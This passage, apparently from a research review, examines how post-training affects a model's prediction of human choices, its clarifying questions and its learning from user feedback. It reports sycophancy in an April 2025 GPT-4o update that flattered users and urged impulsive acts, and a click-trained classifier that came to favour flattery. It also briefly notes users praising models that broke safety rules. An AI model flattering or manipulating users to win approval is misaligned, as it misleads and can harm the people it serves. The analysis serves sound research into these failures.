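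The reversal is evidence against a general loss of ability, which should have made post-trained models worse everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a more specific loss. A base model can often predict well by continuing a pattern, since someone who has rejected three offers may well reject the fourth. If post-training weakens this tendency, models will do worse when a game has earlier rounds, even if approval isn't the cause. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play matters.

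### Could a loss of variety explain the results?

RLHF can make a model's answers more alike, which might make it worse at predicting people, who vary a lot. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) had models write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more similar in wording and meaning than after training on demonstrations alone. Summaries of different posts became only slightly more alike. The models contradicted themselves about as often as before. In a test on general instructions, there was no clear loss of variety, though the measures suited short texts better.

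In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced both quality and variety, although the exact solution for RLHF implies that it should preserve variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on demonstrations preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs can vary too little or too much, depending on the model and the data, and that training on demonstrations can correct either problem.

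The labels seem to be one cause of lost variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically favor familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse*, raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias.

A small addition to the reward shows what this does. Let *q* be the quality of an answer, and let α measure how much raters like familiar text:

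r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(x, y) / β)

If three answers are equally good, training now raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than one. When α equals β, the power is 2, so probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The rarest answer almost disappears, although no rater thought it was worse.

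This isn't enough, because narrower predictions don't necessarily have a much lower correlation with people's choices. We can see this in the earlier example of four situations in which people accept 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time.

| Model's predictions | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% (exactly right) | 0.45 |
| 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% (as narrow as possible) | 0.40 |
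| 96.2%, 98.5%, 99.3%, 99.8% (pushed toward acceptance everywhere) | 0.42 |
| 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% (in the wrong order) | −0.45 |

Narrowing and a uniform push toward acceptance barely lower the correlation, because the model still predicts more acceptance in the situations where people accept more. The correlation becomes negative only if the model tends to predict less acceptance in those situations.

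Many of the post-trained models seem to have had this more serious problem. In bargaining, about a third had negative correlations. Most of these were close to zero, but Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.35 before post-training to −0.36 after it. Post-training must have changed which situations the model associated with acceptance. A bias toward approved behavior could cause this if it is strongest where people are most likely to retaliate, but so could poorer use of the game's history. The negative correlations therefore suggest that narrowing isn't the whole explanation, but they don't prove the explanation that Shapira and colleagues prefer.

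### Predicting text and acting as an assistant

Another possibility is that writing good answers and predicting other people's text require different habits. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured how well versions of Llama 2 and OLMo predicted nine collections of text before and after RLHF. They used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

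perplexity = exp(−average of log π(next token))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity was higher after RLHF on every kind of text, including conversations similar to those used in post-training. The models also became worse at ranking the possible next tokens, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the increase.

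An assistant writing a long answer benefits from knowing roughly where the answer is going. When Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in about 60 of them on average. These repeated phrases worked like an outline, with more varied text between them. By contrast, a model that predicts other people's writing has to allow for every direction the writing might take.

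The RLHF models' predictions were narrow mainly when the models continued their own answers. There, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models' predictions were slightly less certain than the base models'. A record of someone else's game is probably more like text written by people than like a model's own answers, which is another reason to doubt that narrowing explains the results on games.

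Li and colleagues suggest using one model to predict and another to act. An assistant helping someone negotiate a rent increase could use a base model to predict the landlord's response, then use that prediction to decide what to recommend.

### How far do the results on games extend?

The tests measured the probability of a single word, but people usually let an assistant write out its reasoning first. Reasoning might lead a model to account for the grudges people hold, or it might lead the model to the textbook solution. The choices in the tests also had only two or three options each, while real negotiators can propose any price and can walk away angry in many ways.

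All 120 pairs were models with publicly released weights, since outsiders can't test the base versions of models such as Claude or GPT-6. The largest had 72 billion parameters. In bargaining, the base models' typical advantage grew with size, from 0.22 for the smallest models to 0.36 for the largest, which suggests that the problem might persist in bigger models. But this is only a guess, because the newest models also go through much more post-training, with different methods.

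The models in each pair also differ in more than human feedback. Post-training can include machine-written demonstrations and automatic checks, and the study didn't test intermediate versions, so it can't show whether preference labels caused the decline. Laubrock compared intermediate versions and traced a different loss mostly to demonstrations. The same approach would be useful here.

### Can training on human behavior restore the accuracy?

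Shapira and colleagues tested the models without training them on the games. The closest evidence on training comes from opinion surveys, which record what people say rather than what they do. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models to predict how 22 groups of Americans, including Southerners, college graduates and atheists, had answered 3,229 survey questions.

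Suh and colleagues trained the model to predict the full spread of a group's answers. If 40% of a group chose "very likely" and 35% chose "somewhat likely", the model was trained to give those answers probabilities of 40% and 35%. They then tested it on new questions by measuring the distance between the predicted and actual spreads, which is zero when the two match exactly. Mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" adds less to the distance than mistaking it for "very unlikely". The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

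| Source of the predictions | Distance on new topics | Distance on a different survey |
|---|---|---|
| Giving every answer the same probability | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Post-trained model | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model after training on surveys | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Post-trained model after training on surveys | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Another sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

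Before the extra training, the post-trained model did far worse than assigning every answer equal probability, because it often put most of its probability on one option, such as "A". This narrowing matters much more here than in the games, because the distance directly penalizes a model for leaving out answers that people gave. The base model did hardly better than equal probabilities, so a base model isn't necessarily a good model of public opinion either.

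Training on surveys removed nearly all of the difference between the two versions on new topics, but some remained on the different survey. Li and colleagues had less success with ordinary text. Their RLHF models still predicted it worse than base models did, even after further training on the same kind of text. One possible reason is that a survey question has only a few possible answers, so a model can learn to spread its probability among them without recovering everything a base model knows about how people write.

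Asking a model for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, can also help. When Zhang and colleagues did this, simulated donations came much closer to what people gave, according to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*. Post-trained models evidently still have some information about how people vary, even if they don't use it when asked for one answer.

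The form of the training data made a large difference in the survey experiment. When Suh and colleagues trained the base model on each group's most common answer alone, its distance on new topics fell only to 0.163, compared with 0.106 when they trained it on the full spread of answers. A standard preference label has a similar limitation because it marks one answer as better without recording how many people would act otherwise. Records of what people chose, including choices few would recommend, provide that information.

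## Does feedback teach a model to build shared understanding?

A model that predicts people's choices well can still misunderstand the person it is talking to. People reduce this risk by checking with each other. The psychologist Herbert Clark called the result common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share. What a speaker says becomes common ground only when the listener shows that they have understood and accepted it, at least well enough for the purpose at hand.

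Suppose Ana asks Ben to book a table for Friday. Ben asks, "Do you mean this Friday?" This is a clarification, a question that heads off a misunderstanding. When Ana says yes, Ben says "Got it", an acknowledgement. He then asks whether anyone is vegetarian. This is a follow-up, which seeks more information and implies that he has understood the request so far. Ben suggests a place that opens at six, and Ana says, "No, I meant lunch." Her reply is a repair, which corrects a misunderstanding after it has happened. Putting "okay" in front of a question helps to tell a clarification from a follow-up. "Okay, is anyone vegetarian?" sounds natural, while "Okay, do you mean this Friday?" sounds odd, because Ben can't accept a request before he knows what it is.

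Researchers call these moves grounding acts. Demonstrations could show a model when to use them, and preference labels could favor answers that use them well. Whether this happens depends on what the demonstrations contain and which answers raters prefer.

### Fewer checks, at the wrong moments

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people in 300 written conversations involving emotional support, English lessons or attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote its own message based on the conversation so far. Its messages contained 77.5% fewer grounding acts than people's, an average of the drops for follow-ups (64%), acknowledgements (83%) and clarifications (85%). The clarification figure comes from the lessons alone, because GPT-3.5 never asked for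 clarification in the other two settings.

Part of the gap may arise because people often send "I see" as a whole message. A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, so a model's paragraph that opened with "I understand" and then gave advice would not have counted.

Frequency also says little about skill, since a supporter who asks a question after every sentence is tiresome. Shaikh and colleagues therefore measured whether the model used each act at the same points as people did, with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

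κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person asks follow-ups in 28% of turns and a model asks them equally often but at random, the two will agree about 60% of the time by chance (0.28² + 0.72²). Kappa is 0 for this chance level of agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on demonstrations and then with DPO, and tested it on the support conversations after each stage to find out whether post-training causes the gap.

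| Act | Rate: people | Rate: after demonstrations | Rate: after DPO | κ: two people | κ: after demonstrations | κ: after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

After DPO, follow-ups became rarer, but acknowledgements and clarifications became more common. The three together rose from about 33% of messages to 36%, so the rates don't show that DPO made this model check less overall. Agreement with people about timing fell in every row. Each drop is within the margin of error, but agreement also declined over ten versions saved during DPO, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. Some decline was likely anyway, because DPO started from the version with the highest agreement, and that high score may have been partly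 luck. More training on demonstrations had no clear effect.

Mistral's preference data was machine-generated, so Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on people's preferences are more relevant to human feedback. In these models, grounding acts became 7% rarer after PPO and 12% rarer after DPO, and agreement with people fell by about 40% after either method.

One possible reason is that the preference data favored answers without questions. In the set used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Prompting could partly reverse the effect. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, follow-ups rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, far above the human rate, and agreement on follow-ups rose from 0.12 to 0.26. But agreement on clarifications fell slightly below chance. The model could easily produce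 questions but still timed them poorly.

### Who does the checking in real conversations?

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, and users asked about 16 times as many follow-ups as models did. The models over-responded in 45% of their turns, giving more than the user had reasonably asked for. This can be a way to handle uncertainty about what the user meant, since an answer that covers three possible meanings probably includes the right one, but the user has to find it.

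The researchers also looked at conversations in which a person played the assistant. These people over-responded in only 5% of turns, but they clarified in just 2%, the same as the models, so the models' rate isn't low by human standards. Models did leave more work to the user. People corrected the assistant or rephrased their request in about 23% of their turns when talking to a model, compared with 7% when talking to a person. The tasks also differed, and requests to the human assistants, such as booking a hotel, may have left less to clear up.

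Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In the ChatGPT logs, the probability that a user's turn addressed a misunderstanding was 12% at the start and 30% if the previous turn had also addressed one. An early mistake may make later ones more likely, or some requests may be hard throughout.

Shaikh and colleagues used the same logs to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages. They trained a model to predict from the first message alone whether the user would later have to ask for more, clear something up or correct the assistant, and kept the messages for which its predictions were confident and correct. A tested model should ask a follow-up question if the user had to ask for more, ask for clarification if the user had to clear something up or correct the assistant, and otherwise do neither.

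The models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. A small Llama model reached 54% with prompts that told it when to ask, but it had an advantage because those prompts relied on a predictor built in the same way as the one behind the benchmark. The benchmark's standard is also debatable, because a user's request for more after an answer doesn't prove that the assistant should have asked a question first. One message that supposedly calls for clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", but many users would rather have a list of common causes than a question.

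The published RIFTS scores cover GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that period. Newer models ask questions more readily, at least during long tasks. But in *LHAW* (2026), which removed information from such tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any. Google's Gemini models more often asked too little, doing so in 31% of such trials.

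### Why a question earns too little

Models may not ask for clarification even when they can tell that a request is unclear. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous. These rates somewhat overstate their ability to detect ambiguity, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. Still, when asked to answer the questions, the models nearly always did so without seeking clarification, and even the Claude 3.5 models asked about only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. This gap resembles Laubrock's finding that a model can fail to use information it represents when it answers.

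Su and Cardie blame the reward. Raters usually judge one response at a time, and a clarifying question looks incomplete next to a full answer. The question's benefit comes a turn later, after the rater has already judged it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) give the same explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, using requests about "football" as an example.

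Suppose a user asks how long a football match is. For 60% of users, "football" means soccer, which lasts 90 minutes, and for the rest it means American football, which lasts 60 minutes. The model can answer "90 minutes" or ask which sport the user means. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A rater who sees only the model's next response might give the clarifying question 0.3, because it is sensible but doesn't answer the user. Answering "90 minutes" then earns 0.6 on average, twice as much as asking.

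Now suppose the rating comes after the user has replied and the model has answered. If the model is right 95% of the time once it knows the sport, and the extra turn costs the user 0.1, asking earns 0.85. In general, asking is worthwhile if

a − c > p

where *a* is the chance of a right answer after the user's reply, *c* is the cost of the extra turn, and *p* is the chance that the model's first guess is right.

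| Users who mean soccer | Answer at once | Ask, then answer correctly 95% of the time | Ask, then answer correctly 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the model starts out asking a question 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the exact solution for RLHF makes it ask less than 1% of the time when raters judge the next response, and about 58% of the time when they judge the whole conversation. Judging the whole conversation doesn't always favor questions. The model should answer at once when 90% of users mean soccer, or when it makes poor use of replies, as in the last column.

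Automatic checks create the same problem without raters. A math practice question normally contains everything needed to solve it, so a response that asks for more information never matches the correct answer and gets no reward. *ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found that after such training, small Qwen models were more likely to attempt an answer when a question lacked a necessary fact.

They then removed one or two facts from some training problems and rewarded any response to these that didn't attempt a solution. In a test that revealed each problem over several turns, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 47.2% with ordinary training on checkable answers, and to 55.4% with the modified training. Ordinary training helped in conversation too, because it made the model better at mathematics, but it didn't achieve all of the possible gain. The modified reward is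 crude, since a refusal gets the same reward as a useful question.

### Rewarding questions for what follows

The most direct remedy is to collect the label later, as hindsight feedback does. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a rater answers the model's question, sees the response that follows, and then compares the conversation with a direct answer. Several raters do this for the same request, each with a different meaning in mind, and the option that satisfies the most raters gets the label. Direct answers win ties, so a question is preferred only if it satisfies more raters.

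Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users, whose intended meanings came from human annotations of real search queries. Compared with ordinary labels, delayed labels raised a combined measure of correct and complete answers by 4 to 5 points for three small models. They also added about 3 points to accuracy in deciding whether to ask.

**Training on useful questions.** Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, rewarded questions for the information they brought out. GPT-4 read a description of an imaginary user and wrote an ideal answer to that user's request, such as a pasta recipe for a vegetarian. A small Mistral model, which couldn't see the description, then questioned another model that played the user. The researchers scored each conversation by how probable it made the ideal answer:

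score = log π₀(g | t, s)

Here *t* is the request, *s* is the conversation, *g* is the ideal answer and π₀ is the original Mistral model. They kept the best of ten conversations for each pair of user and request, trained the model on the questions it asked in those conversations, and repeated the process. After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's on 72% of tasks.

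Andukuri and colleagues also tested two variants that failed. When they trained the model only on questions, it became worse at answering. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers, it began to make things up about users, probably because those answers mentioned details that the conversation had not revealed. Demonstrations with unfamiliar facts can similarly teach a model to invent facts. The successful version was trained on its own answers, written after the user had replied.

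**Scoring whole conversations.** STaR-GATE always started with questions, so it didn't teach the model when to answer at once. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used a more general reward. After each possible response, they simulated several ways the conversation could continue, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. A response's reward was the average score of these conversations:

score = task success + engagement − min(λ × length, 1)

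Task success might be measured by whether the final code passed its tests. A judge model rated engagement, and λ set the penalty for making the user read and write more. The model could now gain reward by asking a question that led to a better result, and lose reward if the question wasted time.

The researchers trained a small Llama model this way and tested it on writing, coding and mathematics. With one version of the method, the share of difficult math problems solved rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, and conversations became about 30% shorter. Rewards of the same kind based only on the next response did worse, so simulating future turns helped. Prompting the original model to ask questions gave smaller gains and led it to ask some needless questions. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, Wu and colleagues' model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time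 people spent by 10.4%. The model also scored much higher on engagement in simulation, but this is weaker evidence because training rewarded it for high ratings from a similar AI judge.

Later work has focused on getting models to ask fewer and better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewarded a small model for questions that were relevant to a programming task and that a user could answer. The model's questions helped a coding agent as much as GPT-5's did, and it asked an average of 3.0 instead of 5.1. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases. These are large improvements on older models, which almost never asked, though the users who answered the programming questions were simulated.

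### Using the reply

Getting the missing information helps only if the model then uses it. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, on demonstrations from conversations about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterward, they did so about 70% of the time. But even when they correctly chose to ask, Llama's final answers were right only 28% of the time and Qwen's 18%.

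Some of these failures happened because the model asked about the wrong thing and got no useful information from the simulated user, rather than because it misused a reply. The results also cover only one subject, which involves a lot of calculation. But they show why the last column of the football table matters. When a model does this poorly after getting a reply, a reward based on final answers could correctly teach it not to ask.

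Other tests separate the two problems by eventually giving the model all the information, regardless of what it asks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. The 15 models tested performed 39% worse on average than with the complete instructions. They tended to guess early, then stick to their guesses when later messages contradicted them. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a mismatch between what users express and how models interpret it. It recovered much of the loss by having another model rewrite the user's messages.

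Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) show in *Found in Conversation* that training can remove most of this loss. They first trained models on demonstrations of waiting or asking while facts were missing. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school math problems from 44.7% to 55.6%. They then ran the same model with all the facts in one message and with the facts spread over a conversation, and trained it to bring its token probabilities for the final answer in the conversation closer to those from the single message. Accuracy rose to 71.7%, about the same as the original model's accuracy with all the facts in one message.

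Across five models, the method recovered between 75% and 100% of the accuracy lost in conversation. The models evidently could already solve these problems but didn't apply that ability well in conversation. No person had to rate the final answers, because each model learned from its own behavior in the easier setting. However, the smallest model became worse at answering complete requests, and the simulated users were all cooperative.

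### Keeping track of what was agreed

Common ground also builds up over time. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) gives an example from earlier research in which a patient at home first asks a nurse for "the medicine for my back pain in a small blue medicine bottle", and a week later asks for "my back meds". Hua and Artzi tested five models that could process images on a game in which one player repeatedly describes the same four pictures to another. People's descriptions became shorter and settled on the same few words. Without special instructions, no model did this, and three wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. However, GPT-4 was good at following a person's shortened descriptions, so it could benefit from shorthand it had not helped create. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

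An assistant with a memory also has to know which of its suggestions the user accepted. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches. In one version the user agrees, and in another the user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. The researchers gave an assistant credit only if it got both right.

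Four recent small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, scored between 0 and 0.23 with several memory systems, below the 0.25 expected from choosing at random between acting and asking. Even giving a model the full history didn't raise its score above 0.14. Reminding it of the proposal without saying whether the user had accepted it often made things worse. For example, one system carried out 53% of the ignored proposals, up from 26%. Adding a note of whether the user had agreed raised two models' scores to 0.34 and 0.41, but Gemini's stayed near zero, so the missing record was only part of the problem.

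### Feeling understood

Rewarding whole conversations also raises the question of who should score them. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for decisions such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

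People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in parts of the decision that the questions had covered. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants a professional to install the lock, then recommend one who can't come before the deadline. The recommendation matches the user's answer, which may make it look more trustworthy than it is. Zheng and colleagues tested the questions together with the tailored recommendations they led to, so either could have caused these differences.

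A model trained on user satisfaction at the end of such conversations could learn to ask questions because they make people feel understood, whether or not the answers improve the result. CollabLLM's reward offers some protection because it includes task success. A missed deadline would lower that part of the score even if the user never noticed it, as long as the check included the deadline.

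## Can the reactions of ordinary users fill the gaps?

Someone who asks an assistant for a computer program can run it and see whether it crashes, while a paid rater who only reads it has to guess. Users also know why they asked and what their situation is. A person who wants a dinner recipe knows that one guest is vegan and that the shops are shut, and later finds out whether the dinner was edible. Preference labels from raters contain none of this information. Users are a weaker source on the facts they asked about, since they often asked because they didn't know.

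### From a reaction to a training example

The simplest reactions are clicks. Users give an answer a thumbs up or down, ask for a new one, or choose between two shown side by side. A choice between answers can train an ordinary reward model, but a single click has no rival answer to compare with. Developers can instead train a classifier to predict whether an answer will get the click. Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel*. If *s* is 1 when the user clicked and 0 otherwise, and *u* is the classifier's score for answer *y* to conversation *x*, the loss is

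L = −[s × log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) × log(1 − σ(u(x, y)))]

Another classifier predicted whether the user would send a further message within ten minutes.

Meta found these predictions of users' reactions unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users often withheld a thumbs-up from a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the classifier favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, and the classifier came to favor flattery. With the twelfth version of the model, a reward model's preference for the new answers rose to about 71%, but people engaged with the characters less. Meta now uses the classifiers only to help pick which of several generated answers become demonstrations, and bases its main reward on the work of trained annotators.

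What users write contains more information than a click. Researchers call corrections, complaints, rephrasings and thanks in ordinary conversation naturally occurring feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for it in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people mostly test models, and WildChat comes from a free GPT chat service whose users agreed to share their conversations. They labeled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. Most of it was negative. Users rephrased their request, said the answer was wrong, explained how to fix it, or asked for something missing.

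Nobody can label millions of conversations by hand, so a model has to find the feedback. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. Even genuine praise was a poor guide to the quality of an answer. In LMSYS, many users who praised an answer were trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and praised it when it did.

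### Does training on complaints help?

Because of the trouble with praise, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They took requests where the user had complained about the first answer and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or from the request and the complaint. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 examples of each kind. The same stronger model wrote both sets of answers, so any difference between them should come from the complaints. The table shows the results for WildChat, as judged by GPT-4.

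| Training data | Short questions: Vicuna | Short questions: Mistral | Long requests: Vicuna | Long requests: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, training on the teacher's answers with the complaints worked no better than training on the same teacher's answers without them, and Vicuna did worse than before training. With the LMSYS data, the complaints helped only one of the two models, even on the short questions.

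Liu and colleagues suggest that long requests spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan. The improved answer is a vegan recipe, but the training example pairs it with the original request, which didn't mention diet. A model trained on many such pairs learns to add restrictions that most people don't want. Andukuri and colleagues' model began to invent details about users for a similar reason.

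Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting the answer. They give the model its own earlier conversation twice, with and without the user's next message *o*, and compare the probabilities of each token in the original answer:

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

Training makes tokens with a positive *A* more probable and tokens with a negative *A* less probable. In the paper's example, a user who wanted only "yes" or "no" gets a full sentence and objects. If the objection lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.03, *A* is about −3, and training makes the model less likely to continue past "YES". The probability of "YES" itself might rise from 0.7 to 0.9, giving a small positive *A* of about 0.25. The complaint therefore mainly affects the part of the answer that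 the user objected to.

After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3 8B improved on all five tests, for example from 83.9% to 85.0% on following precise instructions. The smaller Qwen3 4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on a general chat test but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard technical prompts. The gains are mostly small, and the tests differ from those Liu and colleagues used, so they don't overturn the result on long requests. But they show that raw conversations can improve a model without anyone labeling them.

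### Corrections that an automatic judge overlooks

The way researchers measure improvement may also hide some of the value of feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) deliberately damaged good answers. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command, so it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash then repaired 86.3% of the damaged answers to technical questions unaided, and 95.6% when simulated feedback explained the fix. For a subset of the questions, telling the model only that something was wrong raised the rate to 89.7%.

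They repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. With the feedback, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 89% of answers, up from 70% without it, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B did so in 53%, up from 26%. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which of two revisions was better, it often missed the improvement. When only the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3 8B. On the damaged answers, revisions made without feedback changed the style more often, which the judge seemed to favor.

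Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this explains why Liu and colleagues found so little benefit when they used a reward model to compare rewritten answers. A judge similar to the model that wrote the answers will tend to miss the same errors, and a user's correction is valuable because it points out those errors.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model could revise an answer with the feedback in front of it, but did not train a model on that feedback. Reading "make it vegan" obviously helps a model make the recipe vegan, but that doesn't tell us what it would do for the next person who asks for pasta. They tried to exclude such personal requests, and an AI filter judged that only 48% of the real feedback applied to other users asking the same thing. The automatic measure of whether a revision resolved the complaint agreed well with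 human annotators on the damaged answers (kappa 0.81), but poorly on real conversations (kappa 0.24). The judge's scores of 34% and 54% depend on the same measure, because it determined which revision should have won.

### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone, and no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well.

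The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what happened.

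OpenAI's explanation is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how little this may take. Say the main reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. If the thumbs reward has weight *w* and the main one has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer's advantage is

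0.5 × (1 − w) − 0.8 × w = 0.5 − 1.3w

With *w* = 0.3, the candid answer still scores 0.11 higher. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the exact solution for RLHF makes the model candid 75% of the time. Raising *w* to 0.45 makes the flattering answer score higher, and the model is candid only 30% of the time. Neither reward has changed, and each might look sensible if tested separately.

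The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes may have contributed and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. The decision to launch is probably the more instructive failure. The clicks used in training and the comparison used to approve the update both measured whether people liked the answers, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please people too much. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics are good.

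### Do people's preferences cause sycophancy?

People suspected that human feedback encourages flattery before the GPT-4o update. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analyzed preference data and found that people, and models trained on their choices, often preferred an answer that agreed with the user over a truthful correction, according to the summary in *Sweet Talkers* (2026). But agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it isn't always a preference for flattery. A user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, should hear that this is correct.

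Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two. They used an AI grader to assess whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each answer agreed with it, then checked whether people had preferred the more agreeable answer. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of test cases.

| Source of the preferences | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
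|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

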